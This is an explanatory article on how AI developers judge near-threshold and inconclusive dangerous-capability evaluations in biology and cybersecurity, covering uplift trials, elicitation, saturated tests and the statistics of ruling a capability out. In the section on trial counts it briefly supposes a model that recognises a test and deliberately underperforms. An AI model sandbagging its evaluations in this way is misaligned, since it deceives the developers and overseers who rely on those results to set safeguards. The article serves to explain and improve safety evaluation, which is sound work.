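# How AI developers judge near-threshold and inconclusive dangerous capability results

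## How test results lead to a verdict on a dangerous capability

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, which could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or cause other large-scale harm. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini) all run such tests and compare the results with capability thresholds. Each developer's safety policy defines these thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Safeguards limit misuse of the model or theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without restriction. The developer's official verdict on whether a model has reached a threshold is called a determination.

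Developers write these policies themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. The policies are voluntary, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them.

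### From threat model to release

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient case to follow because OpenAI went from a first doubtful result to releasing the model in about four weeks, in August and September 2026.

The process starts well before any particular model, with a threat model that describes who might cause harm, how, and what they now lack. For the gravest cyber risk, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes attackers who use a model to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, and so break into military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI derived its Critical capability threshold from this threat model. A model reaches the threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general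 goal.

Developers use proxy tests because testing a dangerous capability directly, for example by letting a model attack a real power grid, would be unsafe. A proxy test measures performance on a safe substitute task, such as breaking into a simulated network. OpenAI runs automated proxies first and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for more evidence from what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as probing by outside experts or a laboratory study.

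On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, based on the model's coding and cybersecurity scores and on expert assessments. Ruling out a capability means showing with enough confidence that the model lacks it, so OpenAI had not yet found that Astra had it. OpenAI still tightened the isolation of test environments, extended monitoring to every use in which Astra acted with tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with added protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026).

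On paper, developers define a threat model, set a threshold, run proxy tests, use the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, add safeguards and then release it. In practice, the safeguards may come before that decision. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company starts work on them once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

### The thresholds in biology and cybersecurity

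OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. High covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, a lower tier of "tracked" levels for less extreme harm.

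| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections or stronger |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (reworded in May 2026) | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
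| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | High-standard security; High-standard misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
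| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against misalignment in large internal deployments |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Attack many hardened systems as described above for Astra | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
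| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; misuse safeguards and a safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN tracked level | Help the same actors enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Misuse safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, without a safety case |
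| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; misuse safeguards and a safety case before release |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025. Its deployment safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and controls on who may use the model with fewer restrictions. For security, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) aimed to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorist groups and most other attackers, but not from states that single Anthropic out. Google DeepMind's security level 2+ similarly takes a baseline from the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A safety case is a structured argument, with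 evidence, that a release is safe enough.

Anthropic has no row for cyberattacks because its own table of thresholds has none. In 2025 it kept cyber operations under "ongoing assessment", saying that the right threshold and safeguards were both unclear, and the July 2026 version still set no cyber threshold. The CB-1 wording is slightly narrower than that of its 2025 predecessor, CBRN-3, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons and did not mention catastrophic damage. OpenAI's wording may also change, because the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework.

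Nearly all of these definitions depend on qualifiers such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "reasonably hardened". None of these corresponds to a particular test score, so somebody has to decide which scores meet the definition.

### What the tests measure

The quantity that matters for misuse is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and a person's money, skill, materials and equipment as the existing rungs of a ladder, to which the model adds more. The same model therefore gives different uplift to a trained virologist with a laboratory than to a student with a laptop, and even a model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly can't provide the centrifuges.

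The usual way to measure uplift is to give one group the model and another group ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how they do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, calls this a human uplift study and notes that it is often a randomised trial. The measured uplift depends on the tools the control group has. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Many search engines now include AI answers, so a trial that lets its control group use them could find less uplift than a trial using either of those baselines.

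Proxies can also give conflicting results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did the physical work in a laboratory, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task, so the novices evidently faced obstacles other than writing the protocol.

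A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and testers do it with better prompts, extra training, more computing time or software that lets the model use tools. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens also scores badly however much it knows, so developers test a "helpful-only" version, one trained not to refuse. Anthropic justified this in its 2025 policy by assuming that attackers might talk a model out of its refusals or steal its weights, and that the refusals would then give no protection.

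A test is saturated once models score so high that developers can no longer use it to tell them apart or show that they are safe. Suppose a test covers a step that every attacker must complete. A model that fails badly, even after serious elicitation, is probably not dangerous by that route. If a model passes, the developer no longer has that reassurance and needs a harder test to find out whether the model can complete the remaining steps.

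### Where judgment remains

Better tests would remove only some of these difficulties. In a hypothetical case, two careful developers, A and B, test the same helpful-only version of a model against a threshold like CB-1, which covers significant help for novices with known biological weapons. They agree on the tasks, the scoring and the test conditions. They also agree in advance that the model reaches the threshold if it raises the share of novices who complete a harmless but comparable laboratory task by 15 percentage points. The scorecard below is invented.

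| Test | Result | Warning line agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on laboratory problems | Model 71% correct, specialists 55% | Specialists' average: crossed |
| Novices write a laboratory protocol | 40% feasible with the model, 20% without | Gain of 10 points: crossed |
| Novices do the laboratory work | 6 of 40 finish with the model, 4 of 40 without | Gain of 15 points: measured gain is 5 |
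| Experts check the model's complete plans | Serious errors in 7 of 10 | Errors in fewer than half: not crossed |

Two results are alarming and two are reassuring, so A and B must decide how to weigh them. Both set the written questions aside as saturated, since earlier models did just as well, and give most weight to the laboratory trial because it comes closest to the act they fear. Another developer might reasonably give more weight to the protocol result, arguing that volunteers in a short trial are less persistent than a real attacker. There is no published formula for settling such disputes. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

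Developers A and B both read the data correctly but disagree about how far below the threshold a result must lie before "not reached" is the right verdict. The measured gain in the laboratory is 15% minus 10%, or 5 points. With 40 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is √(0.15 × 0.85/40 + 0.10 × 0.90/40), about 7.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +19. Developer A concludes that the model has not reached the threshold because the best estimate, 5 points, is well below the 15-point threshold. Developer B requires the whole interval to lie below 15. Because it doesn't, B cannot rule the capability out and treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. With 400 people in each group and the same completion rates, the interval would shrink to between about 0 and 10 points and the two developers would agree, but that trial would be more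 than five times the size of the real one, which had 153 participants.

Developers have tried to set the margin in advance and found it hard. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of sixfold further scaling between a tested model and the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, but it may move an alert threshold if it judges that the model's capabilities are still far from that level. McCaslin and colleagues propose, more modestly, that developers report which results would rule a capability in or out, what would falsify their conclusion, and any notable disagreements over how to interpret the evidence. If developers A and B had done this,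 readers could have seen that they disagreed about the margin, not the biology.

After reaching a verdict, a developer still has to decide what to do about any remaining doubt. Developer A could add the stronger safeguards as a precaution, while B could postpone release and run the larger trial. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and otherwise to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it would still be unable to rule out the risk. OpenAI's framework leaves more to the Safety Advisory Group, which may find that a model has crossed, ask for more research or, if the automated tests stayed under their indicative thresholds, conclude that it has not. B's reading of the scorecard would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards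 automatically under Anthropic's rule, whereas at OpenAI the group would have weighed it as one consideration among several.

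## Why results stay inconclusive when the tests are fixed

In the hypothetical case, a larger laboratory trial would have led developers A and B to the same conclusion. Real developers have found their uncertainty harder to resolve. When Anthropic (2026) announced its rewritten policy in February, it wrote that capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected when it set them. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company still could not tell whether they had passed it.

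Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that a model poses little risk, but passing those tests is not convincing evidence of high risk either. Its search for more evidence included supporting a long trial in a working laboratory. It called the results ambiguous too, especially because such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. The company applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It also acknowledged that its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, which the thresholds were partly meant to help it do.

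### The CB-1 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

The ambiguity remained six months later. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers to vetted users, and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with tighter safeguards for everyone else. The results are in its *System Card* (2026), the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic used three automated tests for CB-1, the threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, each with a cutoff at which it considers a score notable.

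| Automated test | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, first | 0.81 | Above 0.80 | Crossed |
| Long virology tasks, second | 0.87 | Above 0.80 | Crossed |
| Virology quiz | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average | Crossed |
| Screening test | 1 of 10 targets | 10 of 10 targets ("low concern") | Not reached |

The screening test has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, "low concern", by meeting all five grading criteria for all ten targets with at least one method, and the higher one, "high concern", by doing the same with every method.

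Three of the four scores are above their thresholds, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The first virology score is only 0.01 above its threshold, and a model that scored 0.79 would be about as capable. Anthropic had also reported scores above the threshold in February for two earlier models on this pair of tasks (0.89 and 0.91, with five attempts allowed). Every model in that report had already beaten the experts on the quiz, and Anthropic was using the quiz scores only to track the trend.

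Even the trend from one model to the next is hard to discern. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the quiz, and on the new version Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 and the older Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59. On the previous version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic reasonably does not regard these differences as meaningful, which means the quiz can no longer rank the company's best models.

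Only the screening test gave a reassuring result, and Anthropic trusts that test least. The company thinks the automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and accept others that would not, and it intends to drop the test from future system cards. It concluded from all the tests together that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold". In the executive summary, it stated more firmly that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities.

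### Written tests and laboratory work

A test helps a developer decide only to the extent that dangerous and harmless models would score differently on it. Suppose that a dangerous model would pass a test 99 times in 100 and a harmless one 90 times in 100 (both figures are invented). A pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which barely changes them. A failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.10, or one tenth. This is why a pass on a saturated test leaves developers in doubt. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a method of provoking harmful output provides no evidence if it succeeds as often against safe models as against unsafe ones, however high its success rate.

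Making the test harder reveals some of the improvement that an easier format hides. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early form of the virology quiz, in which each question had a single correct choice. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the quiz, asked the two models to pick out every correct statement instead, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

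Models catch up with harder tests too, and the tests then stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) treats this as a general problem for regulators who need stable measurements. Anthropic has also had this problem with tests of AI research ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model in August 2026 because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains.

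Harder written tests still don't measure how much models help people do physical laboratory work, though, and two studies from February 2026 show that the results can differ greatly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems to solve at a computer, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts, who had worked without models, on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. In the other study, novices used models of much the same generation for physical work in a laboratory, and the models made no significant difference to how many people finished.

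Both results can be true, because a novice who gets the right answer on screen must still notice that cells look unhealthy, keep a sample sterile and recover when a step fails. Anthropic listed this need for tacit knowledge among its reasons for doubt in its February 2026 Risk Report, the first of its periodic reports on the overall risk from all its models. Experts disagree about how much such knowledge matters, Anthropic does not know how skilled an attacker would be, and it can only test harmless stand-ins for tasks that a real attacker would spend months on. More runs of the same quiz would not solve any of these problems.

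### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

The laboratory study is the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which is the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

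Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

The ratio of those two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. A non-significant result like this is commonly mistaken for evidence of no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that an ordinary significance test can only provide evidence against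 the hypothesis of no effect, because a small or noisy study will produce a non-significant result whether or not the effect exists.

This trial was large by the field's standards but still too small for its question. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The actual rates were far lower, and at those rates they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

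*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for uplift studies, recommends at least 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It recommends this much power because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. By a standard formula, a study would need about 440 people in each group to detect a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with that power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A laboratory with room for 153 people at a time would need six rounds of eight weeks, or nearly a year.

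Both Halsey and the framework recommend equivalence tests for anyone who wants to conclude that an effect is absent or negligible. In these tests, investigators decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data exclude effects of that size. Hong and colleagues set no such bound, but their interval excludes a tripling of the completion rate and not a doubling. A developer could therefore take the trial as reassuring if it thinks that only a tripling would amount to "significant" help, but not if it worries about a doubling.

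Other results from the trial lean towards some uplift. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Using a Bayesian model that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the model group than the internet group reached the step.

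These analyses deserve less weight than the main outcome. The investigators built the pooled model after learning that few people had finished, and the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the early ones. Even so, the analyses suggest that modest help is more likely than none and that very large help is unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

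### Small groups and divided experts

Most uplift trials have been much smaller. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier ones often had only 8 to 10 participants, and with so few people even a large difference may prove little. In a hypothetical trial, five of the seven people using the model succeed, and none of the three working without it do. The success rates are 71% and 0%. If the model made no difference, the same five people would have succeeded in either group. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, and in 21 of them all five belong to the group of seven. The one-sided p-value is therefore 21/252, or 0.083, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. With one more success in the model group it would be 7/210, or 0.033, so one person's result would decide whether the trial counted as evidence of uplift.

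A real pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory was just as small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common bacterial procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had succeeded. The same calculation as above gives one-sided p-values of 0.26 and 0.50, so the results are compatible with substantial uplift and with none.

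Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and should instead record in detail where participants get stuck. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives nearly the opposite advice. The step-by-step records of Hong and colleagues show that detailed observation can reveal effects that counting finishers misses. But a developer applying a threshold needs to know how large the uplift could be, and a description of where ten people got stuck can't set an upper limit on it.

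Developers also ask specialists to try the model and judge how much it helps, but these assessments involve even fewer people. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches. The average is 2, a score none of them gave. Anthropic used the same sessions in its verdict on novel weapons, and *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, criticised that verdict for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts.

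A larger panel would give a steadier average, but not necessarily a correct one. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, which meant they expected models to more than double the completion rate. Both forecasts were too high. This is only one set of forecasts, but it concerns the quantity that a developer's expert panel has to estimate, and it could be checked against the trial's results.

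### Elicitation and results that go out of date

Weak elicitation may have lowered the results of both studies of novices. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with the same models, so the novices were not using all of the models' ability. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

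Automated tests also have elicitation problems. Anthropic took several of the scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version, and even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, which is probably right because most of the CB-1 scores were already above the threshold. The same behaviour would have been a serious problem on a test where the model had fallen just short.

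Outsiders usually can't judge the elicitation for themselves. Reed and colleagues compared three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available, but found that none fully described the elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. That seems too strong when a model still fails badly at a narrow task after skilled testers have worked on it for months, but developers rarely have months before a release.

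New model releases also complicate slow studies. Hong and colleagues began their trial on 26 June 2025 with Claude Opus 4 among the available models. By the time they published on 18 February 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. The treatment also changed during the trial, because participants in the model group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model releases during a study as a threat to its validity, because people in the control group may start using the new public tools too. That seems to have mattered little here, since four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

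Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had no new human trial for Opus 4.6 and gave the results for Opus 4 instead. Anthropic explained that it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, where it still has to choose between levels of safeguards, because it already protects any model as capable as Opus 4 with ASL-3. This is a sensible use of money, and evidence of uplift from an older model still applies to a newer one that is at least as capable. But evidence of little or no uplift doesn't carry over, so a developer that wants to show its newest model is below a threshold needs a new trial each time. Larger trials would give a clearer answer but take longer to run.

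### How many trials it takes to rule a capability out

Suppose that a developer runs a model through a dangerous task n times and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate were p, the probability of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Unless n is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

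| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Ten failures in a row are thus consistent with a model that succeeds one time in four. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no successes, or 473 if the model succeeds once. A tiny control group also provides little information. In the invented trial with ten people, none of the three without the model succeeded, and the same formula puts the upper bound on their true success rate at 63%.

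Kaur applies this to standard safety tests, which send a model a fixed list of harmful prompts. A few hundred prompts give useful evidence about harms that occur about 1% of the time, but the evidence weakens quickly for rarer harms. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, the odds that its harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur doesn't claim that biological misuse is that rare, only that nobody has shown otherwise.

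A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. If a skilled team's campaign would get harmful help from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. However, those two percentages are hard to know for a real team, because no developer has a model to practise on that everyone agrees is dangerous.

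All of these bounds rest on assumptions that seldom hold. The formula treats trials as independent, but developers often run the same few tasks many times. Suppose a model fails 30 tasks ten times each. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + 9 × 0.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent trials and raises the upper bound from 1% to above 5%. The bound would be even less reliable if the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Every trial would then reflect that one choice, and as Kaur points out, more trials would give the developer little new information.

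The tasks must also represent what an attacker would do, and the grading must be right, which Anthropic doubted of its screening test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, gives conditions under which success on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of them. But the family has to be defined first, and nobody has a complete list of the ways to misuse biology.

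Finally, the bound applies to one attempt, and attackers can try again. Someone with a 1% chance of success who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Many cyberattacks are quick and inexpensive to repeat, while laboratory work is slow and expensive, so a success rate that would be tolerable in biology could be alarming in cybersecurity.

### A formal test for absence

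*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns these calculations into a general procedure. They point out that developers readily show that a model can do something but seldom show, to a proper statistical standard, that it cannot. Their procedure reverses the usual starting assumption of a significance test, that the capability is absent. The tester chooses a safety threshold p₀, the lowest success rate that would be unacceptable, and assumes that the model reaches it unless the results are too poor for that to be plausible. The zero-success formula is the simplest case, and their exact tests also cover models that succeed a few times.

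They also derive power curves, which give the chance that a test will clear a model whose true success rate is below p₀. This chance can be low. Suppose a tester sets p₀ at 1%, runs 299 trials and clears the model only if it never succeeds. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time, but one with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Many models below the threshold would therefore get an inconclusive result, and this would happen more often the closer they are to it.

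Some tests can be run with fewer trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt a sequential test, in which the tester compares the two hypotheses after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence clearly favours one. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. This helps with automated tests, which a developer can stop at any moment, but it would help less with a laboratory trial in which everyone starts on the same day and works for eight weeks.

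Testing for many capabilities at once requires even more trials. If a developer clears a model on ten capabilities, each with a 5% risk of error, the risk of being wrong about at least one is considerably higher. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a 1% limit on the success rate, each capability then needs 528 trials without a success, up from 299.

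*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends applying the same correction leniently because it can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. Uplift studies start from the assumption that the model gives no help, so a strict correction makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead start by assuming that the capability is present, so a strict correction makes it harder to declare the model safe.

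When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. More trials would fix that, but the procedure gives no answer until somebody chooses p₀, and the developers' thresholds are too loosely worded to provide a value. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined stated which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

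## What "reached", "cannot rule out", "not reached" and "inconclusive" mean

Readers need to know what a developer is claiming before they can tell which results would overturn a verdict, and the wording often leaves this unclear. In a single system card, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 has the CB-1 capabilities, that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as having these capabilities.

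Those statements differ in kind, since one is a finding, one is an admission of doubt and one is a decision. The difference had no practical effect for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic already had the CB-1 protections in place. But it could determine whether a developer that hasn't yet built the safeguards can release its model.

### What each verdict claims

| Verdict | What the developer claims | What would make the claim false | Safeguards that follow |
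|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | The model has the ability that the threshold describes | Proof that it lacks the ability, such as a large, well-elicited trial that excludes the agreed gain | Those of the threshold |
| Not reached (ruled out) | The model lacks the ability | One sound demonstration that it has the ability | No new ones |
| Not reached (not found) | The tests did not show the ability | A result in those same tests that did show it | No new ones |
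| Cannot rule out | The evidence is too weak to show that the model lacks the ability | Evidence already in hand that does show this | Depends on the policy |
| Inconclusive | The evidence supports neither "reached" nor "ruled out" | Evidence already in hand that supports one of them | Depends on the policy |
| Treated as reached | Nothing about the model, since this is a decision | Nothing, although the decision may be unwise | Those of the higher threshold |

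When a developer announces "reached", it is describing the model without its safeguards. The label applies even if the finished product refuses every dangerous request, because refusals can fail. It also doesn't show how far past the threshold the model is. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of its model GPT-4o as "medium", although only the model's text had crossed from low to medium, and only "marginally", while its voice stayed at low. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues that such a category may spread more easily among readers than its qualification. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they had played no operational part in its work.

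"Not reached" is the most ambiguous of these verdicts. It can mean "we found that the model lacks this capability" or only "we did not find this capability." If an outside team shows a month after release that novices can complete the dangerous task with the model's help, a developer that made the first claim has to explain its error, while the second claim remains true. The second claim is weaker because it is about the tests as much as the model, and a developer could make it truthfully after carelessly running one easy test.

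For the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5.1 lacks the ability to replace scarce specialists because of weaknesses including poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch. For a separate threshold on harmful manipulation, it wrote only that it did not believe the model had "conclusively surpassed" the threshold, which could be true even if the model were well past it.

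The stronger claim takes much more work. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to make a four-part case before it could leave a fully tested model under its existing safeguards. It had to show that it had considered the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model, that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. It also had to forecast how far results might improve before the next full round of tests.

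Developers sometimes apply an earlier model's verdict to a new model without a full assessment. Under the same policy, Anthropic did not have to test a model further unless it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed in full. The cut-offs were a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI does not ordinarily require additional safety measures for a smaller or adapted version of a model that it has found to be below High. This saves effort and is sound if the original assessment showed that the model lacked the capability, but if it only failed to find the capability, there is even less evidence that the later model lacks it.

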